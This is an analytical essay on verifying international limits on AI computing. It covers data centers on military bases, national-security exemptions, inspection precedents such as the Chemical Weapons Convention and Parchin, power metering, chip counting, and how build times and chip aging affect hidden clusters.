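Data centers on U.S. military bases could serve both commercial and military customers. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* says that its data centers will "primarily support commercial use" and that the service doesn't promise to use them, though a part of the Air Force could still rent space under a separate agreement. The U.S. Army's account of its investment program calls data centers "dual-use projects", and Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (2026) reports that the Army could use them for its own AI and cloud computing. These statements are compatible because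 a company can own a building on Army land and rent one hall to a bank and the next to an intelligence agency. The tenants can also change without any visible construction.

At a commercial site, large second-to-second swings in power suggest AI training. This clue is probably much weaker at a weapons laboratory, because physics simulations also keep thousands of chips working in step. An inspector measuring the El Capitan supercomputer's power draw might struggle to tell whether it was simulating a warhead or training a language model.

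A site's power use gives only a rough estimate of how many chips it has. If a verifier knew only El Capitan's power, added 20% for cooling and losses, and assumed H100s at 1.5 kW each, they would estimate about 24,000 H100-equivalents, a little over half the real figure. The same method would give 34,000 for LineShine, whose benchmark speed suggests closer to 21,000. Errors this large are tolerable for deciding whether to investigate but not for checking a declared number of chips, and newer hardware could make them several times larger.

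Commercial data centers on military land may be easier to verify than government ones, because a commercial landlord leaves evidence that a weapons laboratory doesn't. Carlyle and CyrusOne will have lenders, insurers, equipment suppliers and customers, all of whom keep records. If the owners are willing, they could also let auditors into the commercial halls without giving them access to the rest of the base. This depends on the lease settling access rights before the classified tenants arrive.

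These concerns apply to the United States as much as to its rivals. American analysts suspect that Beijing Military City might hide AI computers, though there is no public evidence that it does. Chinese analysts can point to published American plans for very large AI data centers inside Army bases, and the Army may use some of those data centers itself. China may already have similar arrangements that it hasn't made public. If the United States wanted to inspect a guarded complex near Beijing, it would have to expect a request to see Fort Bliss, and perhaps El Capitan too, unless the agreement exempted such sites.

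## National-security exemptions and inspectors' access to closed sites

Governments that have written binding rules on AI have usually exempted their own military and intelligence agencies. If an agreement to limit AI did the same, a state could openly put the reference site on a military base without breaking any rule. Without an exemption, the agreement would require nuclear powers to let foreign inspectors into weapons laboratories.

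### What existing AI laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the operator is a ministry or a company. A system that also has civilian uses is still covered for those uses, so a cluster with both commercial and military tenants would be only partly exempt.

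The United States, Britain and the EU have all signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights. Article 3(2) lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law. Article 3(4) excludes national defense from the convention altogether.

The United States briefly had a rule closer to what a verifier would want. Section 4.2 of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies and other organizations to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is almost exactly the computing power of the reference site, assuming H100s at 16-bit precision. But the reports went only to the US government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House's April 2025 rules on federal agencies' own use of AI exclude national security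 systems. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

These laws show that defense ministries can get exemptions even when civil society groups object. But none of the laws limits how much computing a state may have, so they don't prove that a future agreement would have the same gap.

### Uranium that inspectors don't follow

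Nuclear inspectors have had to accept a military exemption since the early 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most states from making bombs but not from running submarines on uranium. Under paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, which sets out how the IAEA checks a state's nuclear material, a state that withdraws material from inspection for such a use must tell the agency, promise not to use the material in weapons, and keep the agency informed of its total quantity and composition. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

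In 2023, Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, asked the IAEA to negotiate an arrangement under paragraph 14. No state had used the clause before then, so there is little practical record to learn from.

An AI agreement could copy the basic bargain for exempt uranium, in which a state reports how much it has exempted but not what it does with it. However, inspectors would learn less from a count of exempt chips than from an amount of exempt uranium. Ten bombs' worth of uranium can make at most ten bombs, however long the state keeps it, while the total amount of forbidden training that ten thousand chips can do grows every month.

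The United States has a much broader exemption in its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access and entered into force in 2009. Article 1.b lets the United States decide which activities have "direct national security significance" and exclude them, along with related places and information.

The national-security exemption in Article 1.b does little harm to the nuclear regime, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the United States as a nuclear power and nobody is trying to confirm that it has no nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China as much as anyone else. If it copied Article 1.b, each country could exempt the computers that the other most wanted to check.

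### Letting inspectors in under conditions

Managed access is a compromise in which the host may hide sensitive items but must still let inspectors answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the most detailed versions, because its challenge inspections can cover any site in a member state, including a military base. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, limit chemical tests to checking for banned substances, and have inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It may also log off its computers, which chemical inspectors can usually do without but AI inspectors would be there to examine.

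The convention sets a tight timetable:

1. After a state requests an inspection, the convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, which takes a three-quarters majority.
2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.
3. Within 12 hours of the landing, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
4. The two sides can argue about the boundary of the inspection, but the host must start giving access within 108 hours of the landing.
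5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

A host that uses all its time can therefore keep inspectors out for about five days after the first warning.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a stronger right to enter military sites than any other global treaty, but they have only rehearsed using it. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and even requesting one might reveal the accuser's sources. The 1998 U.S. law that implements the convention also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

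The nuclear test-ban treaty would let a host restrict access to parts of the search area, up to 4 square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total. One 4-square-kilometer zone could hold the reference site's halls more than 130 times over. Those sizes may be reasonable when inspectors are looking for signs of an underground explosion, but for AI it would make more sense to limit exemptions by chips or megawatts than by land area.

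### Parchin and the 24-day procedure

The dispute over Parchin, a large military complex southeast of Tehran, shows what can happen without a deadline. Iran let IAEA inspectors in twice in 2005. On the first visit, they could choose one of the four areas that interested them, and they inspected five buildings there. They found nothing unusual on either visit.

By 2011 the agency had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber for explosives tests, possibly connected with nuclear weapons, in a building inspectors hadn't seen. Early in 2012 it asked to go back. Iran refused, arguing that Parchin was a conventional military site and that inspectors had already been there.

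Satellite images then showed Iran demolishing structures, removing soil and renovating the suspect building. The agency's director general finally went inside in September 2015 and saw no chamber. Iranian technicians had taken samples themselves while the agency monitored them. The samples contained two uranium particles that seemed to be man-made, too few to establish what had happened. The agency concluded that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had been done there.

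The nuclear deal that Iran signed with six powers in July 2015 set a time limit for disputes over inspectors' access. Once the IAEA asked to enter an undeclared site, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, an eight-member commission had 7 days to decide, with five votes needed, and Iran had 3 more days to comply. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had five votes between them, so Iran, Russia and China together couldn't block an inspection.

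An access deadline only helps if someone invokes it. In 2020, Iran kept inspectors out of two other sites for about seven months. The 24-day deadline was never triggered because the IAEA was relying on the Additional Protocol.

Supporters of the deal argued that 24 days was fast enough because uranium particles are so hard to clean up. Computing leaves no such residue, and a data center's chips could keep training while the diplomats argued. The state could also use the time to move the servers, which would fill about 200 trucks at the reference site. The table assumes that the site has H100s running at half their peak speed:

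| Procedure | How long the host can delay entry | Training done in that time | Truckloads needed to empty the site first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour access, as in one draft AI treaty | 1 day | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 an hour |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 5 days | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 40 a day |
| 2015 Iran deal | 24 days | 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 a day |
| Parchin, with no deadline | About 43 months | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 a week |

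Even 24-hour access couldn't stop a site this large from exceeding the 10²⁴ limit, though it might let inspectors detect the violation afterwards. The state would also have trouble hiding the building's purpose. Within three weeks, it could remove every server, but probably not the substation, pipes and cooling equipment. Inspectors would then find a data center without computers, which the state would have to explain.

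### Leaving out what nobody could check

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests, but they couldn't agree on inspections, so the treaty allowed underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the country's borders. Distant instruments could usually detect explosions in the air, but seismologists couldn't always tell a small underground test from an earthquake without visiting the site. The Americans reduced their demand to seven inspections a year. The Soviets, who suspected that inspectors would spy, offered two or three.

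All three countries stopped testing in the open but kept testing underground until the early 1990s. Well over half of all nuclear tests have taken place since the treaty.

An AI agreement that covered only commercial data centers might have a similar result, slowing companies while governments moved the most serious work onto military bases. It would probably be less useful than the test ban. Moving tests underground got rid of most of the fallout, which was much of what the public had objected to, but moving training onto a base would not make a dangerous model any safer.

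In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the cap. Much of the apparent excess arose because seismic waves traveled more efficiently through the rock under the main Soviet test site, which made explosions there look larger. The cap didn't formally enter into force until 1990, after the two sides had agreed to let each other measure explosions on site. A cap on exempt computing could cause a similar dispute if outsiders had to estimate the amount of computing from satellite images of chillers.

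### How AI proposals treat military computers

Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to every cluster above their limit of 16 H100-equivalents. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a similar rule in Article V. It also gives more detail on what might happen at a sensitive site, though it presents its numbers as guesses.

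Article IV of that draft allows exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council agree. The examples don't include weapons work. Article VII addresses military secrecy by requiring the inspecting agency to adapt its methods to how sensitive each cluster is for national security. If the agency still can't get enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off. El Capitan, with 44,000 H100-equivalents, would have to be monitored continuously to the agency's satisfaction or shut down.

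Article X allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, with access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. A majority of the 15 council members must approve each inspection, and none has a veto. This makes inspections easier to block than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objects. The host also has to approve the inspectors. Each country faces at most 20 inspections a year unless the council raises the limit, so checking 30 suspicious tunnels in China would take a year and a half.

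In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. The main difficulty, which they call the "transparency-security tradeoff," is that what a state reveals to prove its compliance may make it less secure. They propose installing special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and sending its output to a jointly verified facility, which would check it without exposing the underlying secrets. They think no one could verify rules on data center computing today, but that it would be possible after five years of serious effort. They are much more pessimistic about verifying rules on AI inside weapons.

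*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes accounting for the use of known data centers from making sure there are no hidden ones. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could in theory do both. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence could help without an inspector entering a closed site. These methods need the least new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Whistleblowers seem less likely to come forward at a closed site, where employees have security clearances and can go to prison for talking.

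*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes a more radical approach. Governments would audit data centers, which *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan, calls "whitesites". They would also make all AI research public, so a weapons laboratory that secretly developed a new model would break the rules even if inspectors had counted all its chips.

These proposals are not fully independent of each other. Aaron Scher is also an author of the Harack report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

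### Why states refuse, and why they sometimes don't

A government has good reasons to keep inspectors out of a weapons laboratory. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that no verification system is "trustless", because each side must still trust the inspectors and trust its rival not to use inspections to collect intelligence. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had done this in Iraq, using UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Governments will also have noticed that the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow after years of inspections, whether or not the inspectors' findings helped the attackers.

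Still, governments have let their rivals into some very sensitive places. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year at missile, submarine and bomber bases. The hosts covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. Both militaries accepted this for years, but the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so access depends on politics as well as on procedures.

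Managed access could be useful even when a state refuses it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is reasonable only if honest states would normally agree. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a base hides a forbidden cluster, and that a cheating state would refuse entry 95% of the time. If honest states would also refuse 80% of the time, because the only option is a full tour, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to just 12%. If a well-designed inspection reduced honest refusals to 10%, a refusal would raise it to 51%. The percentages are invented, but they show why an exemption that lets every state refuse is so damaging, since inspectors would learn almost nothing from a refusal.

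An exemption with no size limit is even worse, because a state wouldn't need to hide anything and its rivals would have to assume that it was using the exemption fully. They would then want exempt clusters of their own, and the agreement would mainly restrain companies and weaker states.

### A cap on exempt computing

A cap would let each state keep a limited amount of computing away from inspectors. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification to argue against worst-case thinking and planning. On that view, a small exemption may be justified if it makes militaries willing to accept an agreement.

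How small it must be depends on the training limit. One H100 at half its peak speed performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations in a year. The largest exempt cluster that would need a full year to reach each limit is therefore:

| Training limit | Largest exempt cluster | Room for El Capitan? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 64 H100-equivalents | No, El Capitan is about 700 times too large |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 640 | No, about 70 times too large |
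| 10²⁷ FLOP | 64,000 | Yes |

Under the stricter agreements, a cap on exempt computing high enough to cover existing weapons computers would be far too generous, so those machines would need some kind of monitoring. Under the loosest limit, a cap could work for a while, but a state could run its exempt cluster for longer than a year, and better algorithms would make the same chips more useful. The cap would also have to cover the whole state rather than each site, or a government could build more sites to get around it.

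A cap could be looser if lawful development continues elsewhere, as it does in *AI 2040*. At the end of 2025, El Capitan had only about 0.3% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a project of that size would have trouble overtaking everyone else.

### Measuring power at the fence

Inspectors could put a meter on the power line where it enters a base, without seeing the computers. Perimeter monitoring has worked at military factories before. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

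A power limit only roughly limits computing, though. El Capitan needs about 36 MW with 20% added for cooling and losses. With chips as efficient as those projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028, the same power could run 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times El Capitan's capacity. Inspectors would have to know which chips were inside, or keep lowering the limit as chips improved.

The base could also generate its own electricity. Inspectors at the gate could count the tankers bringing diesel for a large cluster, but a reactor might run for years without refueling. Armies now plan to put small reactors on bases, so an agreement would need a second meter at the reactor or some check on the heat leaving the site.

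Detailed power readings might reveal when a weapons laboratory was busy. A sealed meter could prevent this by reporting only a monthly total, or only whether the load had gone over the limit. This would hide short swings in power, but those are weak evidence there.

Power monitoring is most convincing when the rule requires the computers to be off. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because the tools for checking what they are running aren't ready. A power meter at the fence could confirm a shutdown fairly well, but a nuclear power is unlikely to switch off the computers that help maintain its warheads.

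### Counting chips without seeing the work

A state could let inspectors count its chips without revealing what the chips are used for, much as New START inspectors counted covered warheads. It could turn the machines off during the visit, cover the screens and let inspectors check a random selection of racks. If inspectors already tracked new chips from the factory to the base, they would mostly need to confirm that the chips were still there.

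The main weakness of counting chips is that a correct count doesn't show what the chips are used for. The chips in the El Capitan supercomputer are publicly known, but they could still be used to break most of the proposed limits. Inspectors can enforce a cap by counting chips, but a count doesn't make it safe to exempt a large cluster.

The draft treaty's Article VII includes the idea of letting inspectors restrict the numerical precision at which chips operate, which might help with weapons laboratories in particular. Because warhead simulations need 64-bit numbers and AI training doesn't, a lock that allowed only 64-bit work would let much of the laboratory's normal work continue. El Capitan's chips are eight times slower at 64 bits. At 35% of its 64-bit peak, the machine could still perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so a lock would weaken it for AI without bringing it under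 the strictest limits. The lock would also stop the laboratory from using AI for legitimate research, and inspectors would need a reliable way to tell that nobody had removed the lock.

Other methods reveal more about the work and are harder for a host to accept. A network tap, for example, would copy the data passing between chips so that a trusted device could compare it with what the owner had declared. In a weapons laboratory, some of that data would describe warheads, so both sides would have to be certain that the device couldn't leak it.

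### Moving large clusters off closed sites

The simplest compromise may be to keep large AI clusters away from places that inspectors can't enter. Harack and colleagues include this among their best practices, "when possible". Under Article V of the draft treaty, states would try not to keep AI chips alongside unrelated computers, and inspectors might have to be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A military could still use these clusters, but it would have to either send its work to a building that foreigners visit or keep its most secret jobs on a small exempt machine.

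The United States is opening military bases to commercial data center developers. *Pentagon Plans AI Data Centers at Military Bases Across Multiple Branches* (Gramegna, 2026) counts at least a dozen bases that the Army and the Department of the Air Force had opened to them by July, and the Army has continued to make offers since.

Most of these projects have not been built yet, so making them easier to inspect would be cheap. The government could draw the base's legal boundary so that all of the leased land lies outside it, and give the data center its own fence, gate and access road. At Dugway, in Utah, the land on offer is former pasture about an hour's drive from the nearest community. Inspectors could probably visit a data center there without going near a weapons laboratory, if the lease gave them access and the military kept its classified computers somewhere else.

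## Build time against the aging of AI chips

Even if a state keeps inspectors out of a hidden site, the chips inside will become outdated. Digging a large site takes several years, and developers train their best models on any one type of chip for only about four years. How much this hurts a cheater depends mostly on whether the rest of the world is still adding chips.

### How long each kind of site takes

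xAI built its first large cluster, Colossus, unusually fast because it started with an empty factory in Memphis. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's report, puts the build time at 122 days and quotes xAI's statement that others had told it to expect 24 months.

New buildings usually take longer. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a 100 MW AI data center takes 22 months to go from announcement or groundbreaking to its first running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. They assume it takes another year to reach full power. They based their estimates for most countries on only a few projects.

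Some projects are much faster. The first phase of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, which at 147 MW is almost exactly the size of the reference site, had power after 13 months. Amazon's site at New Carlisle had nearly 500 MW running within 18 months. At the slow end, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports about 3.6 years for some of the giant sites that Epoch AI tracks.

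Much of the delay comes from permits and grid connections, and a government can often give its own projects priority for both. Among the American projects that Phillips-Robins and colleagues examined, those with their own generators took 13 months on average, compared with 25 for those that relied on the grid. A state with spare power could probably have a data center disguised as a factory running in about a year.

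Digging adds years. Crews who drill and blast through good rock typically advance about 4 meters a day at each working face. In a hall 12 meters wide and 8 meters high, that removes:

4 × 12 × 8 = 384 cubic meters per day

At that rate, one face would take about three and a half years to produce the reference site's 480,000 cubic meters. Four faces could finish in under a year, but crews would have to dig access tunnels first and install power and cooling afterward. Construction would probably take at least two to three years.

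Real projects have been slower. The American air defense center inside Cheyenne Mountain, in Colorado, took about five years in the 1960s, even though it required about half as much digging. Fordow took at least four years from the start of work to its first enriched uranium, and Pickaxe Mountain still looked unfinished after more than four. None of these builders was trying to beat the next generation of chips, so a rich state in a hurry might build faster.

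| Type of site | Likely time until the first chips run |
|---|---|
| Existing factory or warehouse | 4 months to a year |
| New building on the surface | 1 to 3.5 years |
| Existing mine or tunnel | Perhaps 1 to 2 years |
| Newly dug cavern | 3 to 6 years |

The figure for an existing mine is a guess. A data center in a mine needs the same equipment as one on the surface, but everything has to go in through one or two entrances.

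### How quickly chips fall behind

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, a little slower than its estimated average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At such growth rates, most capacity comes from recently shipped chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that chips shipped in the last two years would make up a large majority of the total even if no chip ever wore out.

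Old chips fall behind new ones faster at some jobs than they do in raw speed. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Energy efficiency improves more slowly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year and double in efficiency every 2.7 years. These figures don't quite match, since 40% a year would double efficiency in about two years. The overview also says Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100, from 2020. That works out to 32% a year, which is closer to the 2.7-year doubling time.

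A chip can stop being competitive long before it stops working. For designs since 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. The H100 came out in 2022, so by that measure its use for training frontier models is ending about now.

The hardware's lifespan is more contentious. Critics quoted in Shine's *AI's US$400b problem* say AI chips realistically last two or three years, which Nvidia disputes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace them every four years. One financial analyst told Shine that chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years. But a chip that has lost 90% of its market value still computes as fast as it did when new, and a government with a secret cluster doesn't plan to resell its chips.

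Physical failure matters more to such a government. The article cites a 9% annual failure rate from Meta's training of its Llama models. At that rate, if nobody replaced failed chips, about 75% of a cluster's chips would still work after three years and 39% after ten. The actual share may be higher, since technicians can repair some faults.

### In a race, the hidden share shrinks

Suppose a state hides the 1.5% of the world's AI computing that the AI Futures Project thinks the two governments would fail to find. If the hidden site adds nothing and the world total triples every year, its share after three years is:

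1.5% ÷ 3³ = 1.5% ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056%

The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth of the world total | Share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.0% | 0.44% | 0.20% |
| 2.6-fold | 0.58% | 0.085% | 0.013% |
| 3-fold | 0.50% | 0.056% | 0.006% |
| 3.3-fold | 0.45% | 0.042% | 0.004% |

Failed chips would lower these shares further.

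In a race, a slower build therefore leaves a state further behind. If the world's total computing triples every year, a state that puts its hoarded chips in a converted warehouse after one year starts with 0.5% of that total. A state that spends three years digging a cavern for the same chips starts with a ninth of that share.

The reference site has already aged this way. Its computing capacity matches that of the largest AI data centers of mid-2024, but by November 2026 the largest had eleven times as much.

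A hidden cluster that falls this far behind is nearly useless for overtaking the leaders, but it can still do harm. It is as fast as it was when it opened, so it can still train any model it could have trained then. A model that helps to design a weapon is still dangerous when someone else has a better one, although other countries may have better defenses by then.

### Under a halt, old chips keep their value

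If an agreement stops the production of AI chips, the hidden site's share stays at 1.5%. In practice its position would be stronger than that, because inspectors would limit what everyone else could do with the other 98.5%.

Better algorithms would increase what the hidden chips can do. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI systems that need a city-sized data center today may eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory, and anyone could be hiding that much. Restrictions on research might slow this down, but a government breaking the limit on chips would presumably break the research restrictions too.

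A secret team might improve its algorithms tenfold to a hundredfold over ten years. This is far slower than the historical rate of about threefold a year, but a slower rate seems reasonable for a small group working alone. If 39% of the reference site's chips were still running by then, they could do the work of about 400,000 to 4 million H100s running today's algorithms. The largest data center of 2026 falls within that range. The assumed rate of progress is a guess, but wear alone wouldn't make the site harmless.

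A halt would also make longer training runs worthwhile. A developer with a deadline has to choose between starting now and waiting for better chips and methods. If those improvements multiply what a cluster can do by a factor *f* each year, the best length for the run, in years, is:

best length = 1 ÷ ln *f*

Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense at present, a limit that corresponds to an *f* of about 3.8. If chips stopped improving and the secret team's methods improved by only 50% a year, *f* would be 1.5 and the best run length would be about two and a half years. Running for that long at half its peak speed, the reference site would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly four times the loosest of the proposed training limits.

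So the reference site could matter little under an agreement that lets the world's computing keep growing, but could be decisive under one that freezes it. A strict halt needs much better detection of old chips than a slowdown does. It also gives inspectors more time, because a hidden cluster might need years to get far ahead. But under a halt, a cavern that takes five years to dig is no longer a bad investment, because the chips stored for it lose little of their relative value.

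### Digging the cavern first

A state could dig the cavern first and acquire the chips later, so that they don't age during the digging. This would also resemble ordinary practice. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips typically arrive at the end of construction, so an empty hall with a large power supply might simply be unfinished.

The plan works less well in a race than it seems, because a cavern's power and cooling are hard to expand. Suppose a state finishes a 150 MW site, leaves it empty for three years and then buys the newest chips. If chip efficiency improved by 29 to 40% a year, the site could then run 2.2 to 2.7 times as much computing as it could have at the start. Over the same three years, the world's total computing capacity would grow 18-fold at the latest yearly rate, or 27-fold if it tripled each year. The site's potential share would fall to between a sixth and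 a twelfth of its original level, because the rest of the world would be adding power stations as well as better chips.

Newer racks may not suit an older hall. A rack of four H100 servers draws about 40 kW, and operators can cool it with air. Nvidia's current racks draw over 100 kW and need liquid cooling, and in 2025 the company showed plans for one that would draw 600 kW. Giga Energy, which has a commercial interest because it sells data center equipment, warns that dense racks and liquid cooling can add months to a project that didn't plan for them. The engineering behind this warning is sound. Teague and colleagues put the gap between GPU generations at 12 to 18 months, so two to five generations could appear while a state was digging.

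Denser racks need less floor space, so upgrading wouldn't require digging out more rock, but getting enough power and coolant to each rack would be difficult. Halls designed around huge air shafts would need new pipes, pumps and heavier wiring, which would bring more contractors and deliveries to a site that was supposed to be finished. A careful builder would install a large water supply and plenty of spare electrical capacity from the start, and a verifier could look for both before any chips arrived.

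Cost might also deter some states. At Epoch AI's prices, the land, building and utility works for the reference site would cost about $1.5 billion on the surface and perhaps twice that underground. The state would spend as much on an empty cavern as on the servers, without knowing whether it could get the servers.

Under a working agreement, inspectors would track new chips from the factory, so the state might have to fill the cavern with chips that were already missing from the records. There may be many of these. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be enough for six reference sites. However, many of these chips are probably running in commercial data centers, where inspectors could find them.

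Smuggling on that scale leaves traces in trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. A verifier could repeat the comparison every year for any country suspected of putting smuggled chips in an underground data center.

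### Repairs and deliveries

Once a site is running, it needs constant repairs. At the rate Meta recorded when it trained Llama 3, the reference site would have about 47 interruptions a day. Many would need a technician, but few would need a truck delivery. At a 9% annual failure rate, the site would lose 9,000 chips a year, or about 25 a day. Even if every failure meant replacing a whole eight-chip server, the new servers would fill fewer than three trucks a week. Replacing all the servers every four years would take about 200 truckloads in and 200 out, or about two a week on average. By comparison, digging the site would have taken about 65 truckloads a day. Apart from the technicians' trips, maintenance traffic is therefore a weak signature.

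Failure rates might be lower in a sealed hall. Teague and colleagues report that Microsoft kept 864 servers in a nitrogen-filled capsule on the seabed for two years and that less than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But those servers had no GPUs, and nitrogen wouldn't prevent the faults in optical links that interrupt large training runs.

Spare chips may be harder to hide than the trucks that carry them. To keep 100,000 H100s running for five years at Meta's failure rate, a state would need about 45,000 spares. It could set them aside before the agreement, but it would then have to divert nearly 50% more chips. Otherwise it would have to let the cluster shrink or take replacements from declared data centers. Inspectors could make taking replacements harder by requiring the owner of a declared site to hand in each failed chip, with its serial number, before receiving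 a new one.
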